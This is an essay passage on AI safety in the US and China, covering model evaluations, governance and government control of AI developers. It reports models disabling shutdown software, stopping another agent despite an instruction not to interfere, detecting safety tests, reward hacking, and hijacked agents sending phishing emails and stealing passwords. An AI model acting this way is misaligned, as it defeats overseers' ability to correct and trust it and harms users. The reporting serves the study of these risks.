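Tests of the models avoid some of these problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models for vulnerability to jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's.

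In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results for DeepSeek's most secure model:

- With a common jailbreak, it complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

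These differences are too large to be due to chance, but CAISI answers to a political appointee, the Commerce Secretary, who announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that American AI dominates. An evaluator asked to make that comparison could choose tests on which American models do well.

CAISI's later findings were more mixed, which makes them easier to trust. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that define it, so anyone can run or alter it.) According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. The model resisted attacks tailored to it longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most cyber requests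 that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI stated no malicious purpose, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a model from Moonshot. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was still well behind the best American models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the tests, so the result doesn't rest on American officials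 alone.

Chinese models also differ from one another, even though their developers receive similar grades in the index. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while models from Alibaba and Moonshot resisted it.

Much of the gap with American models may come from the Chinese developers' choice to publish their models' weights. CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters in place, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might use in their own services. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but it reveals little about how carefully the developer trained it. A criminal can also remove an open-weight model's training to refuse, so even a model that does well on these tests has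 limited protection against misuse.

robo attributed DeepSeek's openness to chance. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead concluded that open-weight release is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the rest of the world dependent. The committee was making a case for American action, and a developer with fewer advanced chips has commercial reasons to give its models away. But if Beijing does encourage the practice, the weaker safeguards are partly an effect of the country. American developers can make the same choice, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models.

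Chinese developers are also behind their American rivals. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A developer that is behind can reason that others have already released equally capable models without catastrophe. A Chinese developer in the lead would not have that reassurance and might test more carefully, but it would also be the first to face new dangers, with less experience of looking for them.

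### A Chinese test of a Chinese model

In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The group's core members come from Tsinghua University, and it says DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. The results, reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, concern loss of control more directly than CAISI's jailbreaks do.

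The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when Fangcun also told it to allow the shutdown. This suggests that the model resisted mainly to finish its task, which is less alarming than if it had a settled aim to survive. But an operator may forget the instruction, and 2 percent is a lot for a system that people use millions of times. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

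Overall, the model was safer than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

American and Chinese developers train agents by similar methods, which can produce the same faults in both countries. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI named it as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face, and Alibaba's researchers concluded in June 2026 that it was an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect goal. Neither the political system nor the developer's good intentions has made much difference to such faults so far.

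### Does censorship teach a model to deceive?

Chinese developers have to make political censorship a priority. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching publicly, and 611 had done so by November 2025. Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes leaders' names and events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

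Some people fear that training Chinese AI to censor makes it harder to control. A model learns about Tiananmen from text early in training, and its developer then rewards it for hiding or misstating what it learned. If the model learns a general skill or habit of deception from this, it might later deceive the people supervising it.

The early steps of this argument are well supported. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as American models. An audit of DeepSeek found that the model often included sensitive material in its internal reasoning, then dropped or reworded it in the answer. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of CCP talking points when answering in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

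But published tests up to June 2026 showed no sign that the deception spreads. In a comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5 percent, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models deceived in 47 and 59 percent of cases. These were the only American models included, and they are not OpenAI's best, so the comparison provides little evidence about the leading American systems. It is evidence against the idea that censorship reliably makes a model dishonest.

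That comparison measured how often models deceive. To test how well they deceive, researchers used a hidden-role game called LieCraft. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and every Chinese model tested ranked below them. All of these models are now old, and the ranking probably reflects general ability more than censorship.

American developers also train models to avoid some subjects, such as how to make illegal drugs, and declining to discuss Tiananmen is much the same behaviour. The main concern for the hypothesis should be models that lie by claiming to know nothing about Tiananmen. Refusals and lies are easy to confuse in a test that checks only whether the answer contains the forbidden facts.

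Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model to censor and another to answer frankly, then comparing their honesty on subjects unrelated to politics. An easier test would be to check whether Kimi also deceives more in Chinese than in English on tasks such as reporting its own mistakes. Until somebody runs such tests, the fear that censorship training makes a model less honest in general is plausible but unsupported, and it shouldn't count for much in choosing between first builders. Censorship harms the people who rely on the model for information whether or not it also makes the model less honest elsewhere.

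### Safety research in China

Jackson Wagner, a commenter on Tomás B.'s post, thought China had much less of a community working on the dangers of superintelligence. He asked where China's equivalents of the American and British government institutes were, whether any Chinese developer had published a detailed plan for handling more dangerous models, and whether any staff had resigned in protest.

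Mitchell Porter answered with a May 2024 report from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them. Their subjects included whether models seek power and how people might misuse AI in biology. Many Western readers would have guessed there were fewer papers, but the count doesn't show whether developers used the findings.

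In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a safety framework that resembles those of American developers. It sets two thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that deceives its operators. A yellow line, the lower threshold, is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line marks a risk that developers should not accept. The laboratory's first tests of leading models found that none had crossed a red line. The framework shows that Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously, but the laboratory can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow it.

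The government also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. In July 2025 the academy reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the company now called Z.ai, and rated nine as medium-risk. It withheld the names behind most of its results, so customers couldn't use the results to choose a safer model, and developers that did badly faced little public pressure to improve.

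The answer to Wagner's question about developers' plans is still discouraging, because the three Chinese companies in the index have published no safety framework and largely follow government guidance on the most extreme risks. The index's experts called that approach "complete passivity". It would be sensible if the government demanded enough, but SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules deal mainly with AI applications and their effects on users. The latest national framework lists dangers such as models that conceal their abilities, but puts no mandatory duties on developers as their models become more capable.

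So a Chinese developer's priorities partly reflect what the state checks. It must prepare for questions about Tiananmen before launch, but it doesn't have to publish a test for loss of control. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed the list and said state databases would publish future findings. Colville sees this as evidence that even a developer willing to share information needs the government's permission.

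Law affects American developers too. The Future of Life Institute says that several of them published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Their better grades therefore reflect legislation as well as their founders' concerns, so priorities don't measure a developer independently of its country.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, the top-graded developer, has also become less strict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities got ahead of those safeguards. Version 3.0, which replaced the policy in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending partly on how far ahead of its competitors it was.

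The argument for the change is that a careful developer may make things worse by stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks its next system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's equivalent has a 10 percent chance. If Anthropic pauses and the rival builds its system first, the world faces the 10 percent risk, whereas it may face only the 5 percent risk if Anthropic continues and stays ahead.

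The argument for staying ahead holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, who can believe the same about themselves. It also assumes that Anthropic's progress doesn't make rivals hurry, and that no other developer would join if Anthropic paused. If both developers rush and each system's risk rises to 12 percent, staying ahead has gained nothing. A promise to pause that lapses if competitors keep going is also least likely to hold when a pause would matter most.

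Axios (2026), in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped commitments to pause, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One of the index's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, because other companies could now use the most cautious company's retreat to justify their own.

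Four American developers with different founders and boards all became less cautious under competition, and no election, court or law stopped them. This complicates the argument that a developer's priorities matter more than its country, because that argument depends on caution being a fairly stable trait, so that one could pick out the careful developer and hope it wins. Outsiders could at least see the change at Anthropic, which publishes its policy, by comparing the two versions, whereas the Chinese developers had published no such promise.

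By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither company offered to stop first. Congress could remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival by pausing every American developer at once, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. An American company's willingness to stop therefore depends partly on what Beijing would accept.

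## When a government takes command of a developer

Company heads may no longer be in charge when someone has to decide whether to pause. Officials would want AI that could win a war, and they would fear it in the hands of a foreign power or an ambitious chief executive. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that if a private company is set to build AGI first, its government will step in. A government has far more force than any company. It can monitor the company and take control, or threaten to, once it sees how powerful the company is becoming.

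This prediction depends on officials noticing in time. OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced the attack, and officials in Washington know much less about OpenAI's systems than its staff do. Officials may also decide they don't need a full takeover. A government can become a company's biggest customer, order it to supply a service, or punish it for refusing, while leaving its managers in place. Each of these gives officials some place in the company's chain of command.

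### Legal powers in the United States and China

The most often mentioned American law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement Trump revoked in 2025.

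The act is better suited to buying a product than to running a company. Its regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

The government can classify information it owns or controls, including work that a company does for it under contract. Only people with a security clearance may then see that information, and anyone who leaks it risks prison. If the government classified a training run, journalists, outside testers and most of the developer's staff would lose access to information about it. An employee with a clearance could still complain to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees.

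As a customer, the government can also refuse to sign a contract unless the developer accepts its terms. This may be enough to persuade a company that wants military business.

Chinese law has a similar reach:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep its secrets.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the security services want data for national security or a criminal investigation.
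- The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has declared a mobilisation.
- The Company Law requires companies to provide what a Party organisation needs for its activities.

Lawyers disagree about how much active help China's intelligence law can compel. But a developer that read it narrowly would have to persuade a court that answers to the Party. On paper, both governments could demand a great deal from a developer. The important difference is whether anyone independent can tell the government it has gone too far.

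### The Manhattan Project and nuclear command

Congress, the courts and elections were working normally while the United States built the atomic bomb, but they had almost no influence on the project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which the War Department hid in its general budget. The department told almost nobody in Congress until February 1944, when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed three House leaders. A few senators learned of the project later that year. Voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt in November without knowing that it existed.

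Harry Truman nearly discovered the atomic bomb project by accident. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in military spending, and in 1943 it began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but did not receive his first full briefing on the bomb until 25 April, thirteen days after he became president.

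The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but most didn't know what they were making. This weakened the safeguard that so many people would normally provide, since any of them might object or talk. In July 1945, seventy scientists who did know signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

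After the war, Congress restored oversight by putting nuclear research under a civilian commission and setting up a committee to supervise it. It could do this because the bomb hadn't reduced Congress's power over the president. Congress might not be able to do the same with a secret AI project, particularly if the AI was already doing the work of the officials who would have to carry out Congress's instructions.

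The US president's command over nuclear weapons is one of the least constrained powers in any democracy. The president alone can order their use, and doesn't need the agreement of Congress, a court or the secretary of defense. Officers must check that the order comes from the president. They may refuse a plainly illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide, and the military selects and trains launch crews to carry out orders. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for a launch crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

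The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. The original bombing order let commanders drop further atomic bombs as they became ready. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ruled that they couldn't drop another without his permission. Giving the decision to one elected person protects the country from reckless generals but leaves it without comparable protection from a reckless president. If a government built an AI army on the same model, with strict controls on everyone except the head of state, the army would have the singular loyalty that Forethought warns about.

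### Two wartime rulings

American courts have sometimes stopped a president during a war and sometimes let him proceed. The best-known examples of each are eight years apart, and Justice Hugo Black wrote the main opinion in both.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who was born in California and had stayed near his home in defiance of the army's order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The majority accepted the army's claim that it had no quick way to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. A federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983, partly because government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that undermined the army's case. The Supreme Court disowned its 1944 ruling in 2018.

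During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of steel. On 8 April 1952 he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies that owned them sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law gave him this power, and Congress had considered granting something like it in 1947 and decided not to. Truman returned the mills at once, and a long strike followed.

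Congress's position helps explain why the results differed. In 1942 it had made disobeying the army's exclusion orders a crime, so Roosevelt was acting with its support, while Truman was acting without it. Justice Robert Jackson, who voted against the government in both cases, wrote in the steel case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he defies its wishes. The questions before the courts also differed. Judges can decide for themselves whether a law permits a seizure, but to rule for Korematsu they would have had to doubt what generals told them about a military danger, without access to the generals' information.

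A president who seized an AI company without a law authorising it would be in Truman's position and might well lose in court. He would have a much better chance if Congress had authorised the takeover, or if the case depended on secret evidence about a foreign threat. Even if he lost, the ruling might come too late to matter. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days and could return them more or less as he found them, but a government that held an AI company for that long could copy its models and keep the copies after returning the company.

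### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and a leading AI developer fought over who decides how the military may use AI. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed.

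In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with Americans' data, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

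Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. In making both threats, he treated the company as a danger to the military and also as indispensable to it.

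Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

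Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different places.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Legal definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| First decision | Blocked the government's actions, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
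| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the same two limits in place. Its only stated justification was a four-page memo in which it partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned of hidden ways into the software, but the government later conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

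Anthropic also relied on *Youngstown*, arguing that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. This was the only major claim it lost before Lin, who found that the company hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked that authority. The steel ruling is therefore more useful to a company against government seizure than against a government's refusal to buy from it.

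The judges in Washington were more deferential. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a financial risk to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their September ruling depended on the wording of the second law. The majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, and held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft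 Henderson. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling could also affect a developer that built the law-following AI O'Keefe and colleagues propose. That developer would also be training restrictions into its model, and under the majority's reading its good reasons wouldn't protect it. The Pentagon could call the model a risk because it might refuse something the Pentagon considered legal. A court might treat a refusal of plainly illegal orders differently, but a cautious developer may decide not to risk building such a model.

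Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that this and future administrations could punish "any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed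 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

By late November the court had not announced a decision. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies could use it.

### Who gained from the refusal

This dispute offers plenty of support to people who doubt that democracy protects anyone from a determined government. The president and the defense secretary tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business because it wouldn't drop two limits on what they could do. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and it estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon, meanwhile, could still get AI elsewhere. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers raised no such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon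 deal within hours of the break. The Pentagon didn't immediately lose Claude either, which supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Yet Anthropic never gave in, and its executives stayed free and kept criticising the government. It obtained a court order within 17 days of suing, and the government complied for months. Unlike Ant Group's share sale after Jack Ma's speech, Anthropic's went ahead while the company was still suing the Pentagon, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The day after trading began, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, but he didn't try to halt trading.

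There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and that a profit-seeking company shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. This is a fair point about companies, because voters can't remove Amodei, and a different chief executive might use the same veto for worse reasons.

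But voters can hold the government accountable only if they can learn what the military is doing with AI, and much of that is secret. Allowing "all lawful uses" also relies heavily on laws that Congress wrote before AI could read everyone's messages. Congress could settle the dispute by banning the two uses, or by permitting them under conditions that courts could enforce. The limits would then apply to every supplier, so the government couldn't escape them by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI.

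### The case for a democratic coalition

Forethought wants governments to plan for taking charge instead of improvising. *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes, in effect, the government of the world:

1. The project builds AGI that does what its controllers want. Somebody has to decide whom the AGI obeys when its instructions are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board.
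2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence.
3. Unless others act quickly, this gives the project a decisive lead. It could build an army, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing comparable AI.
4. The board then decides what happens to everyone, including whether to give any of this power back.

The third step requires AI progress to be very fast, to continue for a long time, and to need little help from outside the project. Forethought says nobody knows whether these conditions will hold. It describes its recommendations as weakly held, and they cover only what this scenario makes more desirable.

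If the scenario is possible, how to govern the project becomes a constitutional question, and Forethought thinks companies are badly equipped to handle it. Corporate rules exist to protect investors, and no one has tested them on political power. A chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it once he had AGI. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would rule the world. Democratic government is the best method people have tried for controlling political power, and it has more legitimacy than a company. Forethought also fears that a late government takeover of a private project would be rushed and leave out other countries.

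It proposes that several democracies share control, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. One reason to include only democracies is that the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a project that included everyone. Another is a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent.

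Forethought also argues that admitting every country would add little. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This way of counting makes sense if the aim is a variety of moral views, because the first few million people probably cover most of them. It makes much less sense if representation is supposed to protect people's interests, because by the same arithmetic, replacing a dictator with a junta of ten is worth as much as extending representation from 800 million people to 8 billion.

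Forethought prefers weighted votes, with each country's share fixed in advance. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. One vote per country would give each of around a hundred small states at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The votes would operate under an interim agreement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. This is modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them in 1973.

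### One project or several

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought warned against merging a country's AI companies because a merger would leave no rival with comparable systems to expose a secret loyalty or resist a coup. *AGI and World Government* acknowledges part of the difficulty: a government can step in if the developer is private, but no higher authority in the country can do so if the government leads the project.

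The Manhattan Project kept its work from nearly all of Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, money and public voice. If Claude had come from a government laboratory, Amodei would have been an official whom Hegseth or the president could probably have replaced immediately, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

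A merger could also give executives more influence over the government. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology that Elon Musk helps lead. A judge who ordered the panel to preserve its records called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*.

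Sharing control among several countries might solve the problem, depending on what each country can do alone. Suppose five governments run a project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of trying to misuse it. If misuse requires three of them to cooperate, the chance that enough of them try is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single government. But if each could seize a working copy from a datacentre on its own soil, the chance that at least one would try is about 41 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why physical control of the system matters as much as the voting rules.

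The partners also need to keep their power after the project succeeds. The Manhattan Project included British scientists, and in 1943 the United States promised Britain not to use the bomb against anyone without British consent. Britain gave that consent in July 1945. The next year, Congress passed a law that cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. Most members had never heard of the promise. In 1948 Britain gave up its veto. Partners in an AI coalition could lose their power in a similar way. The Netherlands makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, so it would have leverage while the project was still buying chips. Once the AI could design replacements for those machines, the Netherlands would lose that leverage and have only its vote.

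Forethought's two positions are compatible if a coalition can avoid the dangers of a national project. The coalition would have to agree on its rules early, while it still needed every member, and make it technically impossible for one government to run or retrain the system alone. It would also need inspectors, courts or legislators with enough access to detect collusion among members. V-Dem's lower rating of the United States strengthens the case for outside partners but may also make Washington less willing to accept them. If governments can't agree on such terms, several competing companies under enforceable public rules look safer than a national project, at least until one company is close to a decisive lead.

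## Noticing danger and stopping in time

Several governments that share an AI project can keep one another from misusing it and still lose control of it together. Good intentions aren't enough against loss of control. Somebody has to notice that the system is going wrong, and the warning has to lead someone to stop the work in time. A warning goes through four steps:

1. Someone sees that a system is behaving dangerously.
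2. That person reports it.
3. Someone with authority over the work believes the report.
4. The work stops.

Officials, a court or the voters can each stop a president who orders illegal audits, so he has to get past all three. A warning, by contrast, fails if any one of its four steps fails.

Suppose that in an open but hesitant country the four steps succeed 80, 90, 50 and 30 percent of the time. Multiplied together, these rates mean that a warning has about an 11 percent chance of stopping the work. In a second country, people are afraid to speak but the government can halt anything it likes, so the rates are 80, 30, 50 and 90 percent, and the overall chance is the same. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why each country should work on its weakest step. Perfect reporting would raise the open country's chance only to 12 percent, whereas doubling the success rate of its last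 step, stopping the work, would raise it to about 22 percent.

### Two reactor accidents

The best-known comparison is between two nuclear accidents. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a badly run test, and the reactor exploded seconds later.

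People in both countries had seen the danger years before. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island. In February 1978 an engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that this could end in a serious accident, and urged his company to send operators new instructions. The company still hadn't sent them when the accident happened thirteen months later. An inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also pressed his superiors about the Ohio plant for more than a year, and finally got a meeting with two of the commissioners six days before the accident.

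In 1975, a Chernobyl-type reactor near Leningrad had a partial meltdown, which the Soviet authorities kept secret. In 1983, tests at another plant showed that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. The designers told the plants and promised restrictions, but few people thought the dangerous conditions would arise. Chernobyl's operators didn't know that an emergency shutdown could raise the reactor's power.

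The two systems differed more after the accidents. The company that ran Three Mile Island told state officials about three hours after the trouble began, and reporters had the story that morning, although the company played it down. A presidential commission published its findings in October, including how the memo was ignored. Soviet officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant. They announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That August they told foreign experts that the operators were mainly to blame, and a fuller account of the design's faults took years to emerge.

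Chernobyl did far more harm than Three Mile Island, but Soviet secrecy can't be blamed for the whole difference, because the American reactor stood inside a strong containment building and the Soviet one didn't. It is fairer to compare how each country handled warnings. Before Three Mile Island, Americans who saw the danger could report it without much fear, but the people with authority still didn't act. Openness helped the United States mostly by letting it learn from the accident afterwards. Learning this way is a large advantage with AI if the early accidents are small, but it doesn't help if the first serious one is irreversible.

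### How far bad news travels

Erich Grunewald's case for American AI development, in the discussion of Tomás B.'s question, relied heavily on the reporting step. He cited the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a recent example of what the world could expect. He conceded that the United States had kept the Manhattan Project secret, but said that was a long time ago. Another commenter replied that the United States and China are equally opaque, because the top AI companies publish little wherever they are.

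That reply is about what companies choose to publish. A developer's employees, victims and opponents in court can also reveal information, and they are much safer doing so in the United States. But the reply is right that a free press can't report an accident inside a company if nobody discloses it.

Economic statistics provide a way to measure how governments treat unwelcome facts. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that governments report with satellite measurements of their countries' brightness at night. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake the light. Martinez used democracies to work out how much reported GDP normally rises with a given increase in light, then checked whether autocracies reported more growth for the same increase, as the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis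 Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* explains.

A study of 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 estimates that autocracies overstated their yearly growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the research, gives the example of a country that grows by 2 percent and reports 2.7 percent. The error compounds, so over 21 years that economy would grow by about 52 percent while its government reported 75 percent.

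Martinez found that the gap remained after he accounted for many other reasons autocracies might use light differently, such as having more heavy industry. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate and fewer constraints on doing so, as one would expect if they were cheating. The exact figure is less certain, because estimates of manipulation become markedly smaller if one lets the relation between light and output differ between countries.

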